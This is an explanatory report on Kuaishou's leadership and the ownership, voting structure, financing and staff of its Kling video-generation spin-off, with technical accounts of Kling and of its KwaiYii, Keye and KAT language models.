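# Kuaishou's leadership and the teams behind its Kling and KwaiYii AI models

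## Who runs Kuaishou, and who controls Kling?

Kuaishou Technology is a Beijing internet company whose main product, the short-video app Kuaishou, competes in China with ByteDance's Douyin. Cheng Yixiao, a programmer who had worked at Hewlett-Packard and the social network Renren, released the app in 2011 as GIF Kuaishou, a tool for making short looping animations on a phone. It became a short-video app over the next two years. Su Hua, an engineer who had worked at Google and Baidu, joined Cheng in 2013 and became chief executive. The company earns most of its money from advertising, live streaming and online shopping, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since February 2021.

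Kuaishou's app averaged 417 million daily and 819 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, both records, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). Revenue rose from RMB 126.9 billion in 2024 to RMB 142.8 billion in 2025, but *快手三季度亏损近10亿* (罗, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue in 2026 fell 11.1% from a year earlier to RMB 31.6 billion, and that the company made a net loss of RMB 959 million, compared with a profit of about RMB 4.5 billion a year earlier. Advertising and live streaming both shrank, while research spending grew by 41.9%, which Kuaishou attributed mainly to Kling.

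Kling (可灵) is Kuaishou's family of models and tools that generate video and images, first released in June 2024. A video-generation model learns from large amounts of footage and produces new clips from a written description or a picture. KwaiYii (快意), which Kuaishou introduced in 2023, is a family of large language models, which learn from text to predict how a passage continues and can therefore answer questions, write and summarise. Outside investors have bought part of Kling but not KwaiYii, so most of what follows is about Kling.

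### The founders and their votes

Su ran the company through the listing. He handed the chief executive's job to Cheng in October 2021 and the chairmanship in October 2023. Wikipedia's information box is out of date and still names Su as chief executive. Kuaishou's *Updates to the Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions* (2026), a stock-exchange filing of 31 August, lists Cheng as chairman and Su as an executive director.

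Holding office at Kuaishou is separate from controlling it because the company has weighted voting rights, which give some shares more votes than others. The founders hold class A shares, which carry ten votes each on most resolutions, while everyone else holds class B shares, which carry one. At the 2021 listing, this gave the two men roughly 70% of the votes on about a fifth of the shares, and Su had the larger block. Buybacks, staff awards and any sales will have changed those figures since then. Hong Kong's listing rules end a founder's extra votes if he leaves the board, so Su needs his remaining seat to keep his. Cheng manages the company, but on the 2021 holdings he could not outvote Su, and neither had a majority alone.

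Tencent, the owner of WeChat, was Kuaishou's largest outside shareholder for years. Kuaishou's *Disposal of Shares by a Shareholder* (2026) reports that Tencent sold 272.9 million class B shares on 6 July 2026, reducing its stake from 15.68% to 9.37%. Li Zhaohui, who holds positions at Tencent, was still one of Kuaishou's eight directors at the end of August.

### The July 2026 agreements

Press reports of a Kling spin-off appeared on 11 May 2026. The next day, Kuaishou's *Voluntary Announcement* (2026) confirmed only that the company's board was assessing a restructuring and that the plan was preliminary. The company signed a deal seven weeks later. The fullest public record of the terms is Kuaishou's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026), filed on 2 July.

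Under the plan, Kuaishou gathers the Kling business into one subsidiary, Beijing Kling. That company first transfers any unrelated business to other parts of the group and takes over several companies that have no operations yet but can apply for the licences Kling needs. Lucky Labs, a Hong Kong holding company that Kuaishou wholly owns, buys Beijing Kling, partly through a mainland subsidiary, Beijing Kuailingrui. The seller is a group company that Kuaishou controls through contracts rather than shares, so the purchase also puts Kling under ordinary share ownership. Kuaishou then moves Kling's assets and operations into Beijing Kling in stages, and a subsidiary of Beijing Kling buys the overseas operating company once the Chinese authorities have approved the foreign investment. Some of this had happened by the signing, as Kuaishou already listed Lucky Labs and Kuailingrui as the owners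 of Beijing Kling on 2 July.

New investors could put up to USD 3 billion into Beijing Kling for 16.67% of the enlarged company, which was valued at USD 15 billion before their investment. None of the money goes to Kuaishou. Kuaishou reports 2025 revenue of about RMB 1.1 billion and a net loss of RMB 1.9 billion for the Kling business, calculated as if it had already been separate. It puts annualised revenue for March 2026 at about USD 500 million, and the investors were presumably paying for this faster pace. Growth may since have stalled. *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*, a column on the technology site DoNews, puts Kling's second-quarter revenue at just over RMB 850 million, which annualises to the same USD 500 million, and cites a broker's forecast of no growth in the third quarter.

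Kuaishou's stock market value is less than its stake in Kling would be worth at the price the new investors paid. Tencent's sale implies that Kuaishou has about 4.33 billion shares, which closed at USD 2.60 on 20 November, the day after the third-quarter results, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026). That values Kuaishou at about USD 11 billion, while its 68% of Beijing Kling would be worth about USD 12 billion at the new investors' price. Either Kuaishou's shareholders think that price was too high, or they value an app with 417 million daily users at less than zero. Part of the gap is probably because the new investors' shares come with a way to get their money back and Kuaishou's ordinary shares do not.

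The redemption right lets an investor make the company buy back its stake if agreed events occur. Investors can use it if Beijing Kling has not listed on a stock market by 30 October 2031. If a listing application is pending on that date, they must wait until it fails, lapses or has gone twelve months without result. Investors can also use the right if Beijing Kling misses an earlier deadline. By 30 July 2027, nine months after the payment deadline, it must have bought the overseas business, obtained its telecoms licence and completed any legally required government filings for its AI models and algorithms. Investors with more than half of the investors' votes can extend that date. The buyback price is the original investment plus 8% a year in simple interest, less dividends already paid. If every investor used the right after five years, the total would be close to RMB 28 billion. Beijing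 Kling and its own subsidiaries are jointly liable for this, and Kuaishou lists no guarantee from the parent.

The agreements also set aside up to 15% of Beijing Kling for staff, in three schemes. About half of that was granted on the first day. Gai Kun, Beijing Kling's chief executive, received 3% of the company for free and an option on another 1%. Cheng, who chairs its board, received 1% for free. At the investors' price, Gai's free shares are worth about USD 540 million and Cheng's about USD 180 million. Neither man can sell for at least three years or before a listing. Beijing Kling can take the shares back if Gai leaves within four years, or Cheng within six.

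Kuaishou in turn promised that, once the restructuring is complete, it will not control any other entity "primarily engaged in the business of video generation model" until 2 July 2031 or until it stops being Beijing Kling's controlling shareholder, whichever is later. The promise covers only control of companies whose main business is video generation, so on a plain reading Kuaishou could still build video features inside its own app, hold a minority stake in a competitor, or go on developing language models.

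Under the public terms, investors who together put in more than half of the money have "customary consent rights over certain material matters", but the filing does not list these matters. The largest investor in the August table, a Shanghai fund, supplied under a tenth of the money, so any veto would need several investors to act together. Kuaishou names Cheng as chairman and Gai as a director, and made forming a new board a condition of the deal. It does not say how many seats the board has or who may fill them.

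Two of Kuaishou's four independent directors also invested in Beijing Kling in this round, about USD 15 million each by the end of August. Zhang Fei invested through a company he owns, and Lu Rong through a fund of which she is the general partner. Both abstained from the board's vote on the deal, as did Li, who works for Tencent, which was investing about USD 200 million, leaving five of the eight directors to approve it. As recently as 12 May, Kuaishou had listed Zhang as a non-executive director rather than an independent non-executive director.

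### Where the transfer and the listing stand

Kling's funding round closed on 30 October 2026 with nearly all of the money paid in, about RMB 19.8 billion (some USD 2.9 billion), according to 鞭牛士's *可灵完成增资，完成198亿元融资* (2026). Two investors, a Guangdong partnership and an Abu Dhabi company, dropped out after missing the payment date for a combined total of about RMB 645 million.

The transfer of the business has a separate deadline of 30 July 2027, unless the parties extend it. Reports of the October closing cover only the share purchase, so it is safest to treat the transfer as unfinished. Kuaishou's promise not to compete begins at completion, so it may not bind the company yet.

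The only firm date for Kling's listing is the deadline of October 2031. A DoNews columnist reports that Kling is preparing to file in Hong Kong in early 2027, but gives no source.

### Who can outvote whom at Beijing Kling

Beijing Kling has its own weighted voting rights, and Gai holds them. His shares, up to 4% of the company, carry ten votes each on any resolution at a shareholders' meeting.

The August table in Kuaishou's filing makes it possible to check the result. It divides Beijing Kling into 96,175,864 units of capital, on the assumption that staff have taken up every share and option on offer. Gai's 2,885,276 units count ten times, so the total number of votes is

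96,175,864 + 9 × 2,885,276 = 122,143,348.

Gai holds 3% of the equity but has 28,852,760 votes, or 23.6% of the total. Kuaishou's two holding companies together hold 65,720,173 units, or 68.3% of the equity, and have 53.8% of the votes.

Gai has an option on a further 961,759 units, which the table includes at one vote each. Under the terms in the July filing, he could exercise it once the investors' subscriptions were complete, which happened on 30 October, and he decides whether the new shares carry ten votes each. If they do, the total rises to 130,799,179 votes, with Gai holding 29.4% and Kuaishou 50.2%.

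Because two investors dropped out, everyone else holds a slightly larger stake. The last two columns below apply the same calculation to the October closing, assuming that Kuailingrui's small holding has not changed. The results match the figures 鞭牛士 gives for Gai and Lucky Labs.

| Holder | Equity, August | Votes, August | Votes, August, if Gai uses his option | Votes, October | Votes, October, if Gai uses his option |
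|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou | 68.3% | 53.8% | 50.2% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| Gai Kun | 3.0% | 23.6% | 29.4% | 23.7% | 29.5% |
| Cheng Yixiao | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Investors and staff | 27.7% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.5% | 19.3% |

These figures slightly understate Kuaishou's current voting share because they include staff options, which carry no vote until exercised. Most of those options can be exercised only after a listing. Without the unexercised options, Kuaishou has closer to 58% today and Gai about 25%.

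Kuaishou controls Beijing Kling in the ordinary sense because it can pass any resolution that needs a simple majority. But Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a limited company's articles or capital, or to turn it into a joint-stock company, which is a step toward a listing. Kuaishou has less than two-thirds, so it needs the support of either Gai or a good part of the outside investors to make these changes.

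Kuaishou could also lose its majority through a listing. With all the staff options in use, as in the last column of the table, new shares equal to about 1.2% of Beijing Kling's capital would bring Kuaishou below half of the votes. Companies usually sell several times that amount when they list, so under the present terms Kuaishou would probably lose its majority during a normal share sale or soon after. It would remain the largest shareholder by a wide margin, and the parties may well rewrite the voting terms before then.

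Gai's power in shareholders' meetings is strongly checked, however, because it depends on his job. He loses all his extra votes if he stops being chief executive of Beijing Kling, and he loses the extra votes on any shares he sells. Without any extra votes, he would have about 3% of the votes, or 4% with the option, and Kuaishou would have 68.7%, just over the two-thirds threshold. In most companies, the board can remove the chief executive. The most important omission from the filings is whether Kuaishou can be sure of a majority on Beijing Kling's board.

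### The state's shares

Chinese state bodies have invested in Beijing Kling but hold few votes. The largest national-level state investor, the China Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, joined on 31 August with RMB 1.4 billion, for 1.14% of the equity and 0.90% of the votes. Nearly all of its capital comes from the third phase of China's national semiconductor fund, whose largest shareholder is the Ministry of Finance. An arm of the Shanghai government controls the AI fund's general partner, the firm that manages it.

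The China Internet Investment Fund invested RMB 400 million for 0.33% of the equity and 0.26% of the votes. The stake is small but matters because the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, controls the fund. Kuaishou does not mention the regulator in the filing and names only a holding company that owns 40% of the fund's manager.

Several city and district funds from Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing also invested, as did a fund linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Excluding state-owned banks and brokers, the investors that Kuaishou traces at least partly to a government body or the academy put in about RMB 5.9 billion. That is 30% of the round and gives them less than 4% of the votes. Even together, they could not use the investors' consent rights unless others joined them. They have the same redemption right as the private investors, and the filings describe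 no special share, reserved board seat or separate veto for any of them.

The internet fund is also widely reported to hold a golden share in Kuaishou itself, a small state shareholding that gives the state influence beyond its size. In other Chinese internet companies, including ByteDance, such a stake has been about 1% of a mainland operating company and has come with a board seat. It is reasonable to guess that Kuaishou's works the same way, but the July and August filings do not mention the share.

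The regulator has much more leverage over Kling through its ordinary powers than through 0.26% of the votes. It runs the registration of algorithms and generative AI models in China. Under the terms of the investment round, if Beijing Kling needs a registration and does not have it by the end of July 2027, every investor gains the right to ask for its money back with interest. No filing describes this as a way for the state to influence Kling, and nothing suggests that the regulator has used it that way.

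## Who built Kling, and how is its team organised?

Kling began in Kuaishou's community science line, the department whose algorithms decide which videos each user sees. Gai Kun took charge of the department after joining the company in 2020. In 2023 Cheng agreed to spend heavily on computing power for large AI models and left the planning to Gai, according to Leiphone's *阿里多模态「一门三杰」* (2026), a profile that relies partly on anonymous insiders. At the time, most people inside and outside the company took "large model" to mean a language model, but late that year Gai formed a small video-generation team and found chips for it by leaving fewer for other projects.

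### The response to Sora

OpenAI showed clips from its video model Sora in February 2024, during the Chinese New Year holiday, but did not let the public use it. After the holiday, Gai's team met at a Kuaishou office in Beijing to decide whether to keep improving its existing methods or start again with a diffusion transformer (DiT), the design behind Sora. Gai overruled objections and chose to start again.

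Gai's reasoning was mostly about timing. 钛媒体's *传可灵最新估值150亿美元，腾讯阿里红杉领投* reports, from a public conversation with him, that he expected OpenAI to keep its best resources on language models. He thought Sora would therefore stay closed for some months, giving Kuaishou time to release the first model of that quality that people could use.

The team settled its technical plan within a few working days, and Gai wanted both the model and the product ready in May, according to DoNews' *30亿美元融资后，可灵真正的一把手出现了* (2026), an opinion column that draws on Gai's recollections. The team did not have enough of Nvidia's top chips, so it trained the model partly on chips from AMD and other makers. The column dates the launch to 6 June 2024, while other accounts give 10 June. The first release was a limited test, and paid subscriptions followed in July. OpenAI, which has since shut Sora down, opened it to paying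 users only in December, so Gai was right about the gap.

Nearly all of this story comes from Gai or people who worked with him, and they told it after Kling had succeeded. The dates support the outline. Leiphone reports that a new video-model team usually takes eighteen months or more to produce a first demonstration, and Kuaishou launched a product about half a year after forming its team. It is much less clear how good the abandoned work was, or who wanted to keep it.

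### How Kling makes a video

Five seconds of full-HD video at 30 frames a second contains about 930 million numbers, far too many for a transformer to process directly. Kling therefore first compresses video with a 3D variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together to shrink a clip and rebuild it. The three dimensions are height, width and time, so a wall that stays the same for ten frames does not need to be stored ten times. Published models of this type commonly shrink height and width by a factor of eight each and the number of frames by four, which leaves 1/256 as many positions to process.

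The transformer works on the compressed clip. During training, the system mixes a real compressed clip z with random noise ε. In one common version the mixture is

z_t = (1 − t)z + tε,

where t runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The transformer sees the mixture, the value of t and a description of the clip, and learns to work out which part is noise. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps, following the user's description. The decoder, the second half of the autoencoder, then turns the result back into frames.

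Kling's transformer uses full attention, which relates every position in the compressed clip to every other one. This helps it track a fast-moving object from the first frame to the last. Full attention also requires a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the clip's length. At the same resolution, a 30-second clip needs 36 times as many comparisons as a 5-second clip.

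Most earlier video models added layers to an image generator to handle time. The *KlingAvatar 2.0 Technical Report* (2025), by Kuaishou's Kling team, explains that designs that didn't compress video over time were hard to scale up and let the picture drift as a clip went on. The work Gai dropped probably used this approach, as did much of the field's work in 2023.

### Gai Kun and Zhang Di

Gai had spent his career on advertising and recommendation. After studying at Tsinghua University, he joined Alibaba in 2011 and worked for nine years at Alimama, its advertising arm, where he became a senior technical director. He is listed as last author on the 2018 paper on the Deep Interest Network, a model that predicts whether a shopper will click on an advert by giving more weight to past behaviour that resembles the advertised item. At Kuaishou he also took on the main app business in late 2022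 and some of the chief technology officer's work in early 2023. Former colleagues told Leiphone that his main strengths are recruiting people and persuading them to back a direction. Many of his Alibaba engineers followed him to Kuaishou.

Zhang Di was one of them. A graduate of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, he joined Alibaba in 2010 and moved with Gai in 2020. He worked on recommendation algorithms until early 2023, when he took over the large-model and multimedia team and also began working on KwaiYii. In 2024 he led the construction of Kling's underlying model. Gai seems to have chosen the direction and found the chips, while Zhang was the senior engineer who got the model working. Kuaishou at first gave Zhang the more prominent Kling title. *From Vision to Screen*, its press release on the launch of Kling 2.0 in spring 2025, lists Zhang as "Head of Kling AI" and Gai as head of community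 science.

At the end of April 2025, Kuaishou made Kling a top-level business unit reporting directly to Cheng. The DoNews column calls it the only new unit at that level in about three years. Gai became its head, and Zhang ran its technology department under him. Li Yang ran product and operations. *Exclusive Interview with Kuaishou’s Koling* (Guan, 2025) puts the team behind Kling at under 1% of Kuaishou's 24,700 employees, or fewer than 250 people.

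The arrangement lasted less than four months. On 15 August 2025 Kuaishou announced internally that Zhang was giving up the technology department and that Gai would run it, which put product, algorithms and engineering under one person. Zhang's reasons are not public. He first moved to the video site Bilibili. DoNews' *可灵AI*, a page of dated headlines, lists the move under 9 September. He left within three months and returned in November to Alibaba, where he leads the video model HappyHorse.

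Alibaba released HappyHorse, the model Zhang leads, in April 2026, about five months after his return. It is aimed mainly at merchants on Alibaba's shopping sites, who need cheap, simple clips of products and clothes. Alibaba has also invested in Kling, Gai's company, which makes a competing model that Zhang helped him build.

### Wan Pengfei on Google, chips and data

Wan Pengfei was head of the visual generation and interaction centre in July 2025, when he spoke to the business magazine Caixin at an AI conference in Shanghai. Guan describes the centre as the core technical team behind Kling's video model. It is unclear whether Wan has kept the title through the later reorganisations.

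In Caixin's *Google Is Our Biggest Rival, Kuaishou’s AI Video Chief Says* (2025), Wan called Google a very strong competitor, citing its technology, AI infrastructure and staff. He added that co-founder Sergey Brin was personally overseeing its video models. Google also owns YouTube. Wan thought Kuaishou was slightly behind Google.

Kling's most obvious gap was in sound. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generated speech and background noise together with the picture, whereas Kling made a silent video and added sound afterwards. *Kling-Foley*, a paper from this period, describes a separate model that uses a diffusion transformer to generate sound to match a finished video.

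Wan's other concern was that computing power and data were holding video models back. Better models usually need more computation, which raises the price for users, and training footage takes much more selection and preparation than text. Kuaishou's archive of phone clips is probably a poor substitute for well-described, high-quality footage. Gai has said that Kuaishou's most valuable contribution to Kling was a ready-made team experienced in both analysing and generating video, more than its stock of short videos.

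### One model for every kind of input

By 2025 Kling had paying users and could turn text or pictures into video. Gai decided to rebuild it as a single model that could take text, images, sound and video together, although it would have been safer to keep improving those two functions. The rebuild slowed improvement of the existing product, and no competitor had shown that the new approach would work.

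Gai based his case on the limits of language. A written description cannot specify exactly what a face looks like, so a character described only in words tends to change from one shot to the next. Small expressions, gestures and camera movements are even harder to put into words. Someone who wants to film a scene they have imagined needs to be able to give the model a photograph of the actor or a clip of the movement.

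Kling 2.0 accepted prompts that mixed text, images and video. Kling O1, released in December 2025, combined generation, the use of reference material and editing in one framework. Changing a character's coat might have required a separate editing tool with an older system, but O1 takes both the original clip and the instruction as inputs. Kling 3.0, released on 5 February 2026, extended this approach to sound, producing clips of up to 15 seconds with matching audio.

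Gai describes the change in working method as a move from experiment-driven to vision-driven development. Recommendation teams at Kuaishou can test many small changes at once on different groups of users and keep whichever does best. Each training run of a video model costs far more and takes much longer to judge, so Gai thinks a few people have to choose a direction before the results are available, and everyone else then has to work on it. 钛媒体 credits the Kling team with a habit of carrying out decisions in full even when members have reservations.

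The argument about cost is sound, since no company can run dozens of full-size training experiments side by side, but it is a weaker defence of any particular leader's judgement. Gai's two big choices are known because they worked, and the first followed a route OpenAI had already shown was possible. The second is better evidence of foresight, although several competitors were moving toward combined models at about the same time. The method also concentrates risk, and Kuaishou has since made Gai's extra votes conditional on his staying chief executive.

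### What the technical reports show

Kling's technical reports describe the work in more detail than the people doing it. The first page of the KlingAvatar 2.0 report credits the Kling team as a whole. Projects include talking avatars and sound as well as the main video model, and some engineers focus on making training cheaper. An author page on NVIDIA's developer site lists Guohao Wu, a senior engineer at Kuaishou, as one of them.

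KlingAvatar 2.0 uses a picture, a voice recording and written instructions to animate a person for up to five minutes. Because full attention over five minutes would take so much computation, the system first makes a low-resolution draft of the whole video. It then sharpens selected frames, fills in the short stretches between them in parallel, and finally raises the resolution. Three language-model components, one each for the voice, the picture and the text, plan the shots beforehand. They exchange information over several rounds to resolve conflicts, such as an angry voice reading a neutral script.

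The team tested KlingAvatar 2.0 on 300 cases, 100 each of Chinese speech, English speech and singing. Human judges compared its video with a competitor's and rated it better, the same or worse. The score is (better + same) / (worse + same), so anything above 1 favours KlingAvatar 2.0.

| Compared with | Overall | Face and lip timing | Visual quality | Motion quality | Expressiveness | Following the text |
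|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeyGen | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Kling-Avatar, its predecessor | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 2.47 | 3.73 |
| OmniHuman-1.5, from ByteDance | 1.94 | 1.02 | 1.99 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.08 |

The new system beat all three overall, and its largest gain was in following written instructions, which the planning stage was meant to improve. But the report's figures do not support its claim of superior lip synchronisation. Judges preferred both HeyGen and the older Kling system to the new one on face and lip timing, and rated ByteDance's system about equal to it.

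Some of the gaps are also small. With one judgement per case and no ties, an overall score of 1.26 means about 167 wins and 133 losses, which is at the edge of what chance could produce. If there were ties, chance would be a less likely explanation. Kuaishou ran the test itself on cases it chose, so the comparison with its own older model is probably the most informative row.

### From business unit to separate company

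Gai ran both Kling and the community science line until autumn 2026. On 30 September, Kuaishou announced that he would become a director and chief executive of the Kling company and concentrate on it, and that Cheng would take over community science himself (李, 2026, *快手调整AI组织架构，任命可灵CEO*). Kuaishou's announcement calls Gai by his internal name, Yu Yue. By then, Kling had its own offices and a team that worked separately from Kuaishou's, according to *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0* (杨宸, 2026).

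Several other senior people reportedly joined or left during the year. These moves are less certain than Gai's appointment, because each report goes back to a rumour, a leak or a single outlet.

| Person | Work | Reported move in 2026 | Origin of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Han | Ran Kuaishou's foundation and recommendation models, then held a management post at Kling | Joined Kling in June, left by 18 November | Market rumour for the arrival, one WeChat account for the departure |
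| Hong Liyin | Worked on algorithms for user growth and online shopping | Joined Kling in June | The same market rumour |
| Wang Xintao | Led a team working on video generation | Left by 6 August | Leiphone |
| Wang Meng | Helped develop the first Kling | Left by 11 August | Online leak |
| Liu Xiao | Headed Kling's commercial products | Left by 17 November | One leak account, 大厂日报 |

Li Han's arrival looked like an attempt to fill the gap left by Zhang. Li had also worked at Alimama, where he led work on a tree-based method for searching very large catalogues quickly, and he had run two of Kuaishou's most important algorithm teams since January. 财经网's *消息称快手社科线两位技术高管转岗可灵事业部* (2026) reported the transfer of Li and Hong on 29 June, three days before Kuaishou signed the financing, and the company did not respond. Li apparently stayed for about five months. 凤凰网科技's *消息称可灵AI高管李晗离职，曾执掌快手基础大模型与推荐算法*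 (2026) attributes the news of his exit to the WeChat account 申妈的朋友圈. *快手官宣于越任可灵AI公司CEO* (杨亮, 2026) shows that the same account had correctly reported Gai's appointment in September, so its report of his exit deserves some weight.

Wang Xintao was probably the bigger loss to research. He was a main author of Real-ESRGAN, a widely used open-source tool for sharpening images, and of GFPGAN, which repairs damaged pictures of faces. He had worked at two Tencent laboratories before joining Kling in 2024. Leiphone's *独家丨可灵核心技术骨干王鑫涛离职* (2026) reported that his next employer might be another large internet company. Other outlets repeated the story, citing Leiphone without independent confirmation. There is less evidence that Wang Meng left. He is a computational physicist who had worked at Google and on Baidu's driverless cars, and DoNews traces the news of his exit to an internet user's post.

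Departures were common across Kuaishou before the Kling deal. 华侨网's *多位核心骨干离职，可灵AI的“内忧外患”* (2026) cites a count of more than ten executives at vice-president level or above who left or gave up their posts between October 2023 and October 2025. Still, if most of the 2026 reports are right, Kling has lost several people who made its early models, and the staff shares agreed in July have not stopped the losses. No successor to Zhang as technical head has been publicly identified, and Gai may still be doing that job alongside his own. It is also unclear whether Li Yang still runs product and operations.

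### Kling 4.0 and the competition

The team still shipped its next major model on schedule. Kling offered a lighter version, Kling 4.0 Flash, to some subscribers on 28 September 2026 and released the full model on 15 October. Developers began to get access six days later, according to *Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线* (温, 2026).

Kling 4.0 makes clips of up to 30 seconds in one pass, twice the limit of 3.0, and users can extend them to two minutes. It continues Gai's plan of letting people show the model what they want: a user can supply up to 15 reference items, including ten images and five videos, and set up to ten key frames for the clip to pass through. The model also produces stereo sound and handles fast movement more steadily. TechNode's *Kuaishou launches Kling Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026) describes an image model, released by Kling in November, that both understands and generates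 pictures in one design.

The South Korean director Kim Sung-su saw the difference while using Kling to make a short film about insects attacking a train. He got the look he wanted from version 3.0 in two days, but the insects seemed weightless when they hit the passengers. He fixed this only by redoing the shots with a preview of 4.0, according to 钛媒体's *Kling 4.0发布，可灵AI的估值凭什么反超母体快手？* (2026). Kim was presenting the film in partnership with Kling, so his account illustrates what changed between versions but is weak evidence of how Kling compares with other models.

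Early comparisons put Kling 4.0 at about the level of Alibaba's Wan 3.0 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, according to gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026). ByteDance has replaced Google as Kling's main competitor. Many creators turned to Seedance 2.5 after its summer 2026 release, and Leiphone estimates that Seedance has 70 to 80% of the Chinese market for AI-made short dramas and animated comics. Kling won its place in 2024 by releasing a usable product before anyone else had one as good, an advantage it no longer has.

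## Who makes KwaiYii and Kuaishou's other language models?

Kuaishou had its own language model, KwaiYii, almost a year before it released Kling. It began testing KwaiYii internally in the summer of 2023 and gave its business teams a standard way to connect their products to the model, according to Pandaily's *Kuaishou's Self-Developed Large-Scale Model 'KwaiYii' Makes Its Debut*. Zhang Di ran the large-model team under Gai Kun. Most of Kuaishou's newer language models come from two other groups, Keye and Kwaipilot, which have usually built on Alibaba's open models instead of KwaiYii.

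### KwaiYii in 2023 and after

The first KwaiYii had 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Kuaishou said it had built the model from scratch. On 18 August 2023, the company began testing a ChatGPT-like service with Android users. TechNode's *Kuaishou publicly launches its own large language model that takes on GPT-3.5* (2023) reports that search was the main use because the chatbot could draw on material from Kuaishou's app and so invent fewer facts.

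In comparisons that are now outdated, KwaiYii-13B led the base models on CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, with an average of just over 61%, and Kuaishou thought the chat version approached OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

The family later grew to three sizes (13, 66 and 175 billion parameters), according to a summary on the developer site BestHub. Each size had a base version and a chat version. The best-known product was AI Xiaokuai, a companion chatbot. Kuaishou Tech, the company's engineering blog, describes a variant called KwaiYii-Role, meant to keep the chatbot in character, and another called KwaiYii-Parrot, which plays the user. The team wanted conversations to last more than 200 turns, and a simulated user is presumably an easy way to practise such long conversations.

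KwaiYii may still run inside some of Kuaishou's products, but the Keye and KAT models have different names, and all those with a known starting point were built from versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Starting from Qwen probably saved Kuaishou a great deal of computing power, but its language models now depend partly on what a competitor releases.

### Keye

Keye models take images and video as well as text. Kuaishou launched the first on 26 June 2025 (Kuaishou, *Kwai Keye-VL*, 2025) with open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained model. It combined Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, with SigLIP, an open-source network that turns pictures into numbers a language model can process. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports weaknesses in fine detail, the order of events and difficult reasoning. Version 1.5 followed in September with more emphasis on video.

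The Keye team's *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (June 2026) describes a much larger model. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token (a short piece of text or image), which reduces the computation needed to run it. The team again started from a Qwen model and trained it extensively, on about 3 trillion more tokens in the two main stages.

The main change lets the model handle videos of an hour or more. Keye-VL-2.0 can take in 256,000 tokens at once, and full attention, the method Kling uses, would need a lot of computing at that length. Instead, a small scoring network, adapted from a method by the Chinese company DeepSeek, picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens for each new one. By the end of a long video, the attention calculation covers less than 1% of the earlier tokens. The overall saving is smaller because the scoring network still has to process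 all of them. At half the maximum length, reading the input takes less than a third as much computing as before, and writing the answer takes less than a fifth.

Keye-VL-2.0 scored 74.1 on LongVideoBench, a test of questions about long videos, against 61.6 for a Qwen model of similar size and 70.5 for one about eight times larger. It was also better at finding the moment when something happens. The similar-sized Qwen model beat it on two older video tests and on most tests of still images, so Keye looks strong on long video but not better overall. Its coding results are unusable because the report gives conflicting scores for two tests, 77.1 and 64.2 on one and 39.2 and 71.5 on the other.

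### How KAT-V1 learned when to reason

Kwaipilot is the name of both Kuaishou's internal coding assistant and the group that built it. The group developed its KAT models to address a weakness of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These steps help with hard mathematics problems but waste time on simple questions. In *KAT-V1*, Zhan, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to determine whether each question needs reasoning.

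The team started with Qwen2.5-32B and measured how much each layer changed the information passing through it. About a quarter of the layers changed almost nothing. The team duplicated those layers, which brought the model to 40 billion parameters, and then trained it further.

The model was then trained on about 10 million examples, each labelled to turn reasoning on or off, with reasoning on in about 35% of them. DeepSeek's models produced much of the training material. DeepSeek-V3 wrote direct answers to the easier questions, while a group of AI agents worked through the harder ones by proposing, improving and criticising solutions. At this stage the model could reason or answer directly on request, but it could not choose between them.

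To teach KAT-V1 when to reason, the team used a vote among several model outputs to decide whether each question needed reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short explanation of each decision. KAT-V1 trained on about 3.5 million of these examples, learning to write a brief judgement of the question, select a mode and then answer. The team assigned the mode at random for 1% of the questions to keep the model from copying patterns in the votes too closely.

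The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. Rewarding only correct answers would have pushed the model toward reasoning every time. The team therefore gave one reward for choosing the right mode and another for the answer, and adjusted the answer reward based on whether the mode was right. This stage used about 45,000 questions, most of them hard.

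During this training, the share of questions on which KAT-V1 reasoned fell from about 90% to 66% across ten benchmarks, though it stayed above 80% on the hardest tests. The average response shrank by 19%, from 9,887 tokens to 8,037. Length fell by less than the use of reasoning did, probably because the easy questions had never needed much reasoning.

Users could also override the choice by typing an instruction such as "DO NOT THINK". In one example from the coding assistant, KAT-V1 avoided a 17-second delay on a simple question. Zhan and colleagues do not compare the finished model with the same model made to reason every time, so it is unclear how skipping reasoning affects accuracy.

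### From KAT-V1 to KAT-Coder

The group then focused on programming agents, which read a company's code, edit files and run tests without step-by-step instructions. Zhan, Deng and colleagues' *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) described the first of these models in October 2025. According to the KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers built the next version by training five specialist models and then merging them. The five specialized in fixing software, designing web pages, using a command line, searching the web and general tasks.

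Averaging the specialists' parameters would have damaged what each had learned. Instead, the merged model attempts a task, and the specialist in that field supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next token. Training brings the two closer together. In the July 2026 version, KAT-Coder-V2.5, the quantity to reduce is

Σ w_t · KL(student_t ‖ teacher_t),

where KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are at token t. The weight w_t runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the student's most likely tokens no longer overlap with the teacher's, because the teacher's advice is unreliable once the student has wandered into unfamiliar territory. Keye-VL-2.0 uses a similar method.

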